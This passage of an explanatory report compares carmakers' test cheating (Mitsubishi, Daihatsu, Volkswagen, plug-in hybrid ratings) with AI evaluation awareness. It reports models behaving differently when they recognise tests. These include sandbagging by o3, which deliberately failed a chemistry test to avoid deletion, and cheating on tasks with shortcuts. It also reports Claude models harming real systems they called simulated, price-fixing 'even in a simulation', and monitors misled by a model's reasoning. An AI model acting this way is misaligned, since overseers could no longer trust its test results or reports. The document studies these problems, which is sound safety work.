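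Mitsubishi's case also concerned resistance, and this time the company admitted manipulation. Mitsubishi Motors' *Regarding the Report to MLIT Concerning Improper Conduct in Fuel Consumption Testing*, a summary of its 2016 report to Japan's transport ministry, traces the manipulation to the development of a small car that Mitsubishi sold as the eK Wagon and Nissan as the Dayz. Worried about its competitors, Mitsubishi raised the car's fuel-economy target five times, from 26.4 to 29.2 km per litre. The targets were hardly realistic, but the staff responsible felt they could not question them. Mitsubishi applied for certification in February 2013 with a resistance value that was too low. It then used the same test data to calculate values for other versions and two related models, so cars it had not properly tested were also given false values.

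Nissan discovered the problem. It had left certification to Mitsubishi, but it measured the existing cars' fuel use for its own reference while developing the next generation. The results differed from the official figures, and Nissan asked Mitsubishi to review its resistance values, according to a Mitsubishi statement carried by Motown India. Nissan had its own customers to worry about, since 468,000 of the affected cars carried its name, compared with 157,000 that carried Mitsubishi's, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Mitsubishi Motors Admits to Running False Mileage Tests Since 1991* (2016).

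Mitsubishi told the ministry that since 1991 it had submitted data from a test method that did not comply with Japanese rules, and by late April 2016 it had lost about $3.9 billion in market value, according to Fortune (2016). The ministry had therefore accepted non-compliant data for 25 years without noticing, although using the wrong method is not the same as inventing a value. A panel that included three former prosecutors found that the company had twice failed to act on employees' warnings, according to a later Fortune (2016) report. Mitsubishi stopped selling the four models for nearly three months and sought help from Nissan, which agreed to buy a controlling stake of about a third for $2.2 billion. In August the ministry's own investigation found eight more models with overstated fuel economy, as Toh (2016) reported.

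Nissan (2018) reported improper fuel-economy and exhaust tests on sample cars during its final inspections in Japan.

### Crash tests at Daihatsu

In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, Toyota's small-car subsidiary Daihatsu disclosed that it had falsified side-impact tests by altering the door linings of the test cars. The tests covered about 88,000 vehicles, most of which carried Toyota's badge. That December, an independent committee appointed by Daihatsu reported another 174 irregularities in 25 kinds of test. They affected 64 models and dated back as far as 1989. In some crash tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the impact sensor used in the cars on sale. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules.

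Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models, and its Japanese car factories stood idle into February 2024. The transport ministry cancelled the certificates of three models. It checked the others and let each ship again once it had confirmed that the model met the standards. Falsely certified cars were therefore not always unsafe, but nobody could tell which ones were safe until the ministry had checked them.

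The ministry also told other manufacturers to search their own records. In June 2024 it announced that Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had reported improper tests. These varied in seriousness. For example, Toyota had run some rear-impact tests with a heavier trolley than the rules specified, which is harder on the car but still not the required test.

### What the discoverers needed

| Case | Discoverer | What made discovery possible | Time before discovery |
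|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | University researchers, then CARB | Cars anyone could rent, portable instruments, and the power to refuse a certificate | About 6 years |
| Hyundai and Kia | EPA | Production cars, a test track and the makers' declared values | About 2 years |
| Mitsubishi | Nissan, a business partner | Its own fuel tests and a reason to run them | About 3 years for the false value, 25 for the wrong method |
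| Daihatsu | A whistleblower | Inside knowledge of how staff prepared the test cars | Up to 34 years |

The West Virginia researchers could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's permission because they needed only the cars, instruments, a published emissions limit and $69,000. But they could not inspect the software or compel the company to answer questions, and excess emissions can go unexplained for years. Thompson and colleagues note that a 2011 study by the European Commission's research centre had already found diesels in Europe emitting an average of four to seven times the limit on the road. Volkswagen admitted nothing until a regulator with its own test results was ready to stop it selling cars.

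Road tests like these also reveal only large deceptions. The Passat's emissions varied about fourfold between routes, so nobody could have identified a car that emitted 50% more on the road than in the laboratory. EPA could detect a much smaller error at Hyundai and Kia because it repeated a controlled measurement and knew what result to expect. Most of the corrected labels fell by only one or two miles per gallon.

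Daihatsu staff altered the test car before crashing it. Buying a car from a dealer and testing it honestly would not have exposed this, because that car might have passed. Only the records, or someone who had been there, could reveal the alteration.

People inside Volkswagen and Mitsubishi also knew about the deception. Volkswagen engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in effect, not to get caught. Others raised concerns when the company extended the software to use the steering wheel angle. These complaints went to managers who had approved the deception or needed its results. The employee who departed from the company's account in August 2015 spoke to a regulator rather than to those managers.

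Four discoveries cannot show how common such cheating is, because they don't show what share of cases outsiders find. If outsiders find half of all cases, four more remain undiscovered, and if they find one in ten, 36 more do. Further searches did find more cases. In Japan, the ministry's request after the Daihatsu case led to the discovery of five more companies, and CARB's wider screening exposed a second Volkswagen engine. But both searches began where there was already reason for suspicion, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the industry.

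EPA's 2012 audit comes closer to a fair sample because it covered cars from many makers, but it measured only how freely the cars rolled. Volkswagen's diesels had been on American roads for about three years by then, and a test of that kind could not have detected their emissions cheating.

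## Did on-road testing and fuel meters close the gap for cars?

Tests with portable instruments on public roads had revealed the excess emissions of Volkswagen's diesels in America, and from September 2017 the European Union required a similar test for type approval of new car models. For fuel consumption, it instead introduced a new laboratory test and later required a meter in every new car with a combustion engine.

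### Road tests for nitrogen oxides

A technician attaches the instruments to the exhaust, and a driver takes the car onto public roads for 90 to 120 minutes. Roughly a third of the distance is in town, a third on country roads and a third on motorways. The rules limit temperature, altitude and harsh acceleration. Traffic, hills and stops still differ on every run, so software like Volkswagen's would have no published pattern of speeds to recognise.

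The EU let cars exceed the laboratory limit in on-road tests, partly because portable instruments are less accurate and partly to give makers time to redesign their engines. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. On the road, new models could emit 2.1 times as much from 2017 (168 mg), 1.43 times from 2020 (114 mg) and 1.1 times from September 2023 (88 mg). Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued over the allowance, which they regarded as in effect a weaker limit. They won in 2018 but lost on appeal in 2022, because the higher court held that cities had no standing to sue.

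Even the first allowance was strict for its time, since earlier road tests had found that European diesels averaged several times the limit. Independent road tests, such as those by the German motoring club ADAC, have since found much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under the new rules than from earlier ones. The original rules covered temperatures from −7 to 35 °C, so a pass was no evidence of how much a diesel would emit in colder weather, such as in a Finnish January.

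A pass-or-fail road test suits NOx because a clean car can stay under the limit on almost any ordinary route. It suits fuel consumption less well because buyers and tax offices need to distinguish models whose consumption differs by only a few per cent, and traffic or hard acceleration can change a car's consumption by more than that.

### The new laboratory test

The WLTP replaced the NEDC for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. Using German drivers' fuel logs, Dornoff and colleagues found that cars from 2018 emitted 32.7% more CO2 on the road than their NEDC figures, but only 7.7% more than their WLTP figures.

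The gap narrowed because the official figures became more realistic, not because cars used less fuel. The European Commission's research centre puts values from the new test (WLTP) 21% above those from the old one (NEDC) on average. A car rated at 5.0 litres per 100 km in the old test would get about 6.05 in the new one. If it used 6.6 litres on the road, its gap would fall from 32% to 9% without any change to the car.

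Then the gap began to grow again. Dornoff and colleagues put it at 14.1% for 2022, from only about 2,700 cars. Small samples had misled the ICCT before. Its first estimate for 2018, from about 500 cars, was also 14%, which would have meant no growth. Díaz and colleagues, using newer logs from the same website, still find about 8% for 2018 but only 11–12% for 2021 to 2023, and no further rise in 2024. They count less CO2 per litre of petrol, which alone would lower the 14.1% to about 11%, so a rise from 8% to 12% is a better estimate than one from 8% to 14%. Makers may be learning to exploit the new test as they did the old one, but drivers' logs don't show why the gap grew.

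The European carmakers' association, ACEA, rejected the 14% figure. According to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, ACEA called the drivers' data "not fully representative" and pointed to fuel meters as the only official source. The meter data later showed a gap larger than 14%.

### Readings from fuel meters

Carmakers collect the meters' readings wirelessly or when a dealer services the car, and inspection stations have also collected them since 2023, according to the European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*. New models approved under the Euro 7 rules, which began to apply on 29 November 2026, must send the readings wirelessly.

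Carmakers fit the meters and supply much of the data that others use to judge their official figures. ICCT's *Coming back to reality* (2022) stressed that the readings are useful only if the meters are accurate. Carmakers must demonstrate that accuracy to get type approval. TNO also found that early meter results agreed well with its own Dutch studies, which gives the readings some outside support.

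Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 7.8 million cars. They calculated each car's gap and weighted the results by the number of each kind sold.

| Year of registration | Gap, combustion cars and ordinary hybrids | Share of these cars in the data | Gap, plug-in hybrids | Share of these cars in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 41% | 265% | 54% |
| 2022 | 18% | 32% | 323% | 38% |
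| 2023 | 19% | 13% | 401% | 16% |

A gap of 401% means the cars emitted five times the official amount. The one-point rise for combustion cars is much less certain than the rise for plug-in hybrids. The 2023 sample is small and may contain too many expensive cars, which are more likely to send data wirelessly. Without the weighting, the 2023 gap for combustion cars would be almost 23%, so the choice of method changes the gap by more than the one-point rise.

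The gap also varied widely between makes. Over the three years, it averaged 9% at Toyota and 26% at Renault and Fiat for combustion cars and ordinary hybrids. If each had its maker's average gap, a Toyota and a Renault both officially rated at 5.0 litres per 100 km would use about 5.5 and 6.3 litres on the road. A buyer comparing the official figures would not see that difference.

Why do the meters show 19% for 2023 when the drivers' logs show 12%? Díaz and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear but suspect that company cars account for much of the difference. These make up about 60% of new registrations in Europe, and earlier ICCT work found that their gap was about 8 points higher than that of private cars. The website's users mostly drive private cars. If private cars have a gap of 12% and company cars 20%, a fleet with 60% company cars has a gap of

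0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 20% = 16.8%

That accounts for about five of the seven points. The rest could come from differences between Germany and the whole EU, or between drivers who log every tank of fuel and those who don't. Both figures can be right if the lower one is applied to private motorists and the higher one to the fleet.

Average official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, from 147 to 106 grams per kilometre, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. They attribute the real reduction to battery-electric cars. Among cars with a combustion engine, official emissions fell by 16% and real emissions by 1%.

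The 15% figure is probably too low, however, because the 2018 estimate relies on drivers' logs and the 2023 estimate on meters, which give gaps 5 to 7 points higher in the years covered by both. If the logs understated the 2018 gap by 6 points, real emissions fell by about 19% overall and by about 5% among cars with an engine, still well short of the official improvement.

The meters have so far measured the gap without narrowing it, because their readings affect neither a car's official figure nor its maker's fine. EU law requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could stop the gap growing by adjusting makers' emission results from 2030. Díaz and colleagues argue that the data would allow such adjustments from 2027.

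### How a plug-in hybrid gets its figure

In September 2026 the EU released readings for cars registered in 2024. The campaign group Transport & Environment analysed them in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* and found that about 220,000 plug-in hybrids emitted an average of 145 grams of CO2 per kilometre on the road, against 24 in the official test. A year earlier the figures were 138 and 28. The ratio rose from about five to six mostly because the official figure fell. If that figure had stayed at 28, the ratio would have been 5.2.

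Plug-in hybrids save some CO2, but less than official figures suggest. *Towards zero CO2 emissions* (2025), a study from the Commission's research centre, estimates average road emissions of 131 grams per kilometre for petrol plug-in hybrids, 149 for ordinary petrol hybrids and 166 for non-hybrid petrol cars. Plug-in hybrids therefore emit about a fifth less than non-hybrid petrol cars, while an official figure of 24 grams implies a saving of more than four fifths.

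Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe*, describe how the test works. The laboratory charges the battery fully and repeats the test cycle until the battery is nearly empty, then drives at least one more cycle in which the engine does most of the work. This gives one emissions figure for each mode, and a weighted average of the two becomes the official figure:

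official CO2 = UF × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − UF) × (CO2 in engine mode)

The utility factor (UF) is the share of driving that the rules assume is in battery mode. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) gives the example of a car that emits nothing in battery mode and 160 grams in engine mode. Its official figure is 40 grams with a utility factor of 75% and 120 grams with a utility factor of 25%.

The laboratory measures how far the car goes in battery mode, then reads the utility factor off a curve in the regulation instead of measuring it. A second laboratory that bought the same car and tested it correctly would find the same range, two emissions figures and utility factor, and would therefore confirm the 24 grams. The replication gap would be zero, and the entire sixfold error would lie in the test-to-use gap.

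The curve dates from 2014, when hardly any Europeans drove plug-in hybrids. *Development of a European Utility Factor Curve for OVC-HEVs for WLTP* (Eder, Schütze and colleagues, 2014) had no representative data on how people used them, so it used trip records from about 1,400 conventional cars, many of them supplied by Fiat, and assumed that every driver would charge the battery fully once a night. Two of the five authors worked for BMW. The report acknowledged the lack of data and recommended replacing the curve once enough plug-in hybrids were on the road, perhaps around 2020.

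Eder and colleagues also gave each car equal weight, however far it travelled, which favoured short-distance drivers. Suppose two cars can each go 40 km on a charge. One covers 30 km a day, all of it on the battery, and the other covers 160 km, a quarter of it on the battery. The average of 100% and 25% is 62.5%, but the two cars together drive only 70 of their 190 km on the battery, or 37%. Their total emissions depend on the lower figure. Eder and colleagues considered distance weighting more accurate in principle but unsuitable for their data.

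Plötz and colleagues compared these assumptions with fuel-meter readings from about a million plug-in hybrids. The cars covered about 40% of their distance in battery mode but only about a quarter with the engine off, because the engine can still start in battery mode, for example when the driver needs a lot of power. In that mode the cars used an average of 2.8 litres per 100 km, or 64 grams of CO2 per kilometre. Even drivers who charged at every opportunity would therefore have emitted about twice the official average, so infrequent charging explains only part of the gap.

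T&E's *Still smoking* (2026) attributes the growing gap mainly to a shift towards heavier, more powerful cars with longer ranges and electric motors too weak for them. A bigger battery raises the utility factor (the share of driving assumed to be electric), which lowers the official figure whether or not the owner plugs the car in.

### The dispute over the correction

EU governments agreed in July 2022 to revise the utility factor to reflect actual driving, as Table.Media's *EU reassesses hybrid vehicle emissions* (2022) reported. The formula divides the car's range by a set distance, and the revision raises that distance. It was 800 km at first, rose to 2,200 km in 2025 and was due to rise to 4,260 km in the next step. Because only the ratio of range to distance matters, the 2025 rule gives a car with a range of 80 km the same utility factor that the original rule gave a car with a range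 of 29 km. The next step would give it the factor that the original rule gave a car with a range of 15 km.

The factors below come from putting 80 km into Eder and colleagues' formula. The official figures are for LeRaffl's example car, and the last column shows the average gaps Plötz and colleagues estimate for real cars under each rule.

| Rule | Utility factor at 80 km | Official figure of the example car | Estimated average gap |
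|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2024 | 87% | 22 g/km | More than 300% |
| From 2025 | 59% | 66 g/km | About 100% |
| Planned next step | 38% | 99 g/km | About 40% |
| Needed to match combustion cars | 25% | 120 g/km | About 20% |

T&E gave a lower estimate of 18% for the gap that would remain after the planned step. On either estimate, the step would have removed most of the gap without any change to the cars.

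Plug-in hybrids make up about a tenth of EU car sales. If a carmaker sold that share, and its plug-in hybrids were like the example, the planned step would raise its fleet average by 3.3 grams. The penalty is €95 per gram for every car sold, so a carmaker that was already at its limit and sold a million cars a year would owe about €310 million.

Källenius and Zink (2026) put the carmakers' case to the Commission's president in a March 2026 letter, *Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, written for the carmakers' association ACEA and the suppliers' association CLEPA. Källenius also runs Mercedes-Benz, whose plug-in hybrids had the largest gap of the 14 makes that Díaz and colleagues compared. They argue that the technology is improving, since the average electric range rose by about 10 km in a year to 78 km in 2024. They also argue that because the share of electric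 driving varies from about 15% in Romania to almost 50% in Scandinavia, governments should provide cheaper and more plentiful charging instead of penalising the cars. They warn that a tighter utility factor would disqualify most plug-in hybrids from incentives reserved for cars below 50 grams, devalue investments and threaten jobs.

The first argument fits the data badly, because average road emissions rose by 5% in the same year that ranges grew. The second has some merit, since drivers clearly respond to the price and supply of charging. But even the best countries in the letter are below the 59% that the 2025 rule assumes for an 80 km car. The two shares are not quite the same measure, because the utility factor includes distance on which the engine helps. The warning about jobs and investment may well be right, but it doesn't show that the official figure is accurate. A government that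 wants to support plug-in hybrids could raise the 50-gram threshold and still publish a realistic figure.

The German carmakers' association, the VDA, proposed changing drivers' behaviour instead. Plötz and colleagues estimate that showing drivers their share of electric driving would save at most 7 grams per kilometre, and that cars that required a charge every 500 km would save another 2 or 3.

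The Commission confirmed in June 2026 that it would make the next correction on 29 November. On 28 November it proposed postponing the correction until 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km, with the delay applying retroactively from 29 November. It said the delay would give makers time to invest and would reward longer ranges, according to *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026), a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News. Potter, in *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*, adds that the Commission wanted to spare makers paperwork. The Commission intends to update the factor regularly from road data starting in 2030.

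The freeze is not yet final. Member states and the European Parliament can object, and LeRaffl reports that the committee of national representatives will vote on 8 December. If the freeze passes, the cars it covers will keep a factor that Plötz and colleagues associate with road emissions about twice the official figure. Using a model that builds on German government projections, they estimate that dropping the next step permanently would add 7 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions by 2045. A delay to 2030 for some of the cars should add less.

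Carmakers have already adapted to the 2025 correction. T&E found that in the models they upgraded, longer electric ranges offset three quarters of the resulting rise in official CO2. T&E sees this as evidence that stricter factors lead to better cars. It might equally mean that carmakers are fitting bigger batteries just to bring the official figure back down, and only fuel-meter readings from those cars can settle the question.

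### Checks after certification

Authorities once did little to check a car after approving it unless something went wrong. EU law now requires national authorities to check official CO2 figures by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission. A 2018 law, which has applied since September 2020, also requires each country to test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in the previous year. It allows the Commission to test cars itself, order recalls throughout the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. With about ten million new cars a year, the minimum is about 250 tests across the EU, and only some of those concern emissions. Makers therefore have more reason to fear the size of the fine than the number of tests.

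The United States has long relied on retesting. Carmakers run their own certification tests, and EPA repeats about 15 to 20% of them at its Michigan laboratory. If EPA chose 15% at random, a carmaker's chance of escaping detection would be 85% if it falsified one test, but only 20% if it falsified ten (0.85¹⁰). Retesting a modest share can therefore deter systematic cheating.

Independent retesting deters only cheating that repeating the test would reveal. Volkswagen's diesels would have passed the same test however many times it was honestly repeated, and so would a plug-in hybrid rated at 24 grams of CO2 per kilometre. Other kinds of measurement exposed Volkswagen, Hyundai and Kia.

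In 2025 the US Congress cut the fine for missing the fuel-economy standard to zero, and in February 2026 EPA repealed its greenhouse-gas limits for cars. As a result, carmakers have less reason to falsify their US fuel figures, and the government has less reason to pay for checking them.

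## Can an AI model behave differently because it recognises a test?

Volkswagen's diesels passed every honest repeat of the official test because their software recognised it. Language models can often recognise tests too, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. "Recognise" here means that a model's answers, or the activity inside it, differ between test material and ordinary use, which implies nothing about whether the model is conscious.

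People often run three claims together: that a model can tell a test from ordinary use, that it says so, and that it behaves differently as a result. Only the change in behaviour makes a safety result wrong. Suppose a model behaves badly in a share b of the situations it takes for real and a share a of those it takes for tests. It correctly takes a share r of tests for tests, and wrongly takes a share f of ordinary use for tests. If the situations are otherwise alike, the rate of bad behaviour in use exceeds the rate in the test by

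(r − f) × (b − a)

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests as tests and mistakes 10% of ordinary use for a test. If it misbehaves in 2% of the cases it believes are tests and 10% of the rest, it will misbehave in 3.6% of tests but 9.2% of ordinary use. If it misbehaved equally often whether or not it believed it was being tested, tests and ordinary use would show the same rate, however well it recognised tests. If it misbehaved more often when it believed it was being tested, a recognisable test would make it look worse than it is.

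### Telling tests from ordinary use

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025, and The Decoder reported that most models overestimated how accurately they could tell tests from ordinary use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites another study from that year, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised alignment tests from their transcripts and often identified their exact purpose.

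O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper, that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time when the UK's AISI examined it, up from 72% for its predecessor. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test, since a model that called everything a test would score 100%.

Asking the model may also put the idea of a test into its answer. A probe avoids this by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built probes for six open-weight models. They wrote the "test" direction as the average difference in activations between 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then scored questions from MASK, a published honesty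 test, and real users' chats by how far each lay in that direction. At each model's best layer, a random MASK question scored higher than a random chat more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is a modest success, and choosing the best of many layers somewhat overstates it. At several layers the probe did worse than guessing. MASK questions also differ from chats in style and subject, and the probe may be partly responding to those differences. Heidari and colleagues showed that a random direction did not separate the two sets as well, but this does not rule out that the probe's direction tracks style.

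Larger models seem to be better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes on 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and found that awareness rose with size. The ability can also spread quickly. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

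### Saying so

Models seldom mention that they have recognised a test. Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessor at identifying tests, but it mentioned recognising one in only 2.3% of AISI's interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor. Anyone who relied on the transcripts would have wrongly concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

Heidari and colleagues also found that open-weight models rarely mention being tested. They collected 3,000 answers to MASK questions from each model and had GPT-5.4 grade them for signs of test awareness. For every model, at least 93.9% of answers contained none, and explicit statements were extremely rare. The grader was told to choose the lower score when in doubt, so it may have missed faint hints. More surprisingly, questions that the probe rated as more test-like were hardly more likely to draw a remark about testing (the correlation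 never reached 0.19). Yet when the researchers pushed the activations in the "test" direction, models generally mentioned tests more. The internal signal can therefore affect a model's answers, but reading those answers is a poor way to detect it.

In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 had significant awareness of testing and grading, which it did not always express. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that stated awareness was in line with earlier models, and also used a tool that translates the model's activations into sentences. In one simulated conversation lasting many months, a user became heavily dependent on an early version of the model, which kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the tool described the activations as representing a graded exercise. The model raised the possibility of a role-play or a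 test in its written reasoning only much later. It behaved well throughout, so this is evidence that it recognised a test without saying so, but not that the test gave a wrong result.

### Changing the belief and measuring the behaviour

To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change its apparent belief that it is being tested and keep everything else the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organisation, did this by editing a model's written reasoning. When they removed its remarks about being tested, it acted covertly against its instructions more often, and when they inserted such remarks, it did so less often, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. The model may still recognise the test after its remarks are deleted, in which case the experiment understates the effect.

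Hua describes how Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model mention testing less and sometimes misbehave more. Ivanov quotes a 2026 Anthropic card that reports "moderate increases in misaligned behavior" from suppressing one such signal. In Claude Mythos Preview, suppression led to more cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions but little change in deception or power-seeking, according to a page of notes on that model's card, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*.

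Altering activations is a crude method because it can disturb a model in other ways, so some of the extra misconduct may have nothing to do with tests. It may also fail to remove the model's belief that it is being tested completely. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examined this with a model trained to produce a marker in its output during tests, which researchers could count. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated brought the marker close to zero, and altering its activations worked less well. Telling it that it was in deployment also had a much weaker effect than denying the evaluation, possibly because a deployed model can still be under evaluation.

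A plain sentence in the prompt can also have a large effect on a commercial model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that had a tempting shortcut, both with and without a line announcing a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour".

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
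| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs on peralice's own collection of such traps, against about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it did exploit a flaw in an ordinary coding task, so its average may be low partly because the traps were easy to recognise. peralice calls the work very tentative. The comparison in the table uses one task and one added line, chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work. Besides revealing the test, a line about measuring behaviour may also prompt the model to behave well.

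Models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. The experiment shows that a model can hide an ability when given a reason to, but it does not show that recognising a test is enough to make it do so. Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5.1 and found no sign that it had affected the results.

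The experiments show that recognising a test can change behaviour in some models and situations, but they don't give readers a way to correct a published score for this effect. Developers and testers have sometimes responded by withholding a verdict. Anthropic left out the full results of a set of blackmail and murder scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had so often remarked that they were tests. Apollo found no serious misconduct in preliminary tests of a later Claude model, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the tests could provide much evidence either way.

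### When the model takes real systems for a simulation

A model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious case, the model kept stating that its surroundings were simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company now thinks that the models were reckless and that some interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task.

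Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a risk of misconduct this severe. The company later simulated the situation, and Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a report on a simulated business, describes similar but milder behaviour. Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" but pursued it anyway, and it often excused misconduct on the grounds that the customers were not real.

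In the formula, a is larger than b in these cases, and the harm depends on f, the share of real situations that the model mistakes for tests. But f is very difficult to measure in a simulation. The models in Anthropic's replica correctly judged that it was fake, so their behaviour there is uncertain evidence of what they would do if they mistook a real situation for a test. Anthropic also cautions that an automated investigator was trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates.

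### A defeat device that nobody wrote

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their defeat device on purpose. An AI developer could do something similar, since researchers have already trained a model to print a marker in tests. But a model may also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

Models develop the ability to recognise tests during ordinary training. Heidari and colleagues traced this in the Olmo models, whose developer publishes versions from several stages of training. The distinction between tests and chats was already present in the base model, before it was trained to be an assistant, and became clearer after the first stage of that training. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested increased in o3 and newer models during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), even though the purpose was to improve their capabilities. In the experiment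 with Apollo, the share of responses with such reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. The Apollo speaker in FAR.AI's talk attributed the increase in Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly to alignment training.

Training might teach a model both to recognise tests and to behave differently in them. A model in training works through huge numbers of artificial, graded tasks, and it can earn a higher reward by attending to what the grader wants. Anthropic suspects that, because so many of its training environments are simulations, its models tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. If a developer rewards good conduct only in exercises that are recognisable as such, a model that behaves well only in exercises earns the same reward as one that behaves well everywhere. However, nobody has yet traced a particular change in a commercial model's behaviour to this cause.

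An honest developer can therefore publish a wrong result. In the invented example at the start of this section, the developer measures 3.6%, and an outsider who runs the same recognisable test also gets about 3.6%. The replication gap is close to zero, and the whole error of 5.6 percentage points is in the test-to-use gap. Volkswagen's diesels showed the same pattern, but investigators could look for software, documents and people who knew about the deception. If a model acquired the behaviour in training, the developer may not know about it or have any record of it.

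The comparison with Volkswagen is less useful for judging the size of the problem. Volkswagen's software switched between set modes, with an enormous effect on emissions. The experiments on Claude mostly found moderate or uneven effects, and in Fable 5.1 the line about a benchmark made little difference. A defeat device is also designed to make the product look better, whereas a model that treats its situation as unreal may look worse in a test.

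California's regulators caught Volkswagen's recalled cars by departing from the expected test pattern. An outsider can check an AI model in a similar way, by changing only the signs that it is in a test and comparing its behaviour. The experiment by peralice needed only one extra line in the prompt and enough runs to detect a difference, without access to the model's activations.

### Making tests harder to recognise

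Testers can try to make their tests more realistic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), inconsistent data and unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness in open-weight models depended on whether the task itself was plausible, not on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions that asked the models to reflect on their situation eliminated awareness even in capable models. That change is easy to make, but a drop in remarks about testing does not prove that a model is behaving naturally, because remarks and internal signals were only weakly related in Heidari and colleagues' models.

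Long tests are also hard to keep realistic. Anthropic admits that flaws in its simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is being tested, and that the messages from supposed colleagues are written by a language model and may read that way.

Tests built from real use have a more realistic starting point, since a real user wrote the request and the files are genuine. OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks is an example. Anthropic starts some of its audits from real internal sessions, but does so sparingly. An audit that relies on a few sessions could become too specific to those situations, and a session recorded with one model can look unnatural to another. Developers hold most of these records, so an outsider usually has to ask for them. Neither company has shown how much this approach reduces the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use.

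Observation after release covers real use, so it does not depend on a convincing imitation of it. It can find rare events that tests missed, though sometimes late. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the earliest of the four security incidents, which dated from January 2026 and came to light in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and other tests, found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The transcripts were mostly the company's own records, not customers' conversations, but their number gives an idea of how much material a search for rare misconduct may need to cover.

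The model's account of its situation can mislead the monitor as well. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the most serious incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that they had no real consequences. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning can also make the monitor miss harm. In another incident, the monitor found nothing suspicious in the actions alone, and flagged the harm only because the model had identified it in its reasoning.

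## Does it matter who chooses and pays the tester?

Even when nobody can recognise or manipulate a test, the tester may misreport the result if they have a reason to report a good one. People most often suspect testers that the tested company chooses and pays, as carmakers do for type approval and AI developers do for contracted testing. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where four economists and the pollution regulator changed the rules for a randomly selected half of a group of factories.

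### How factories bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have an annual environmental audit. A private auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chose the auditor and agreed the price. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards in the rules. An auditor could keep a client for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to requalify every two years, and the board could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

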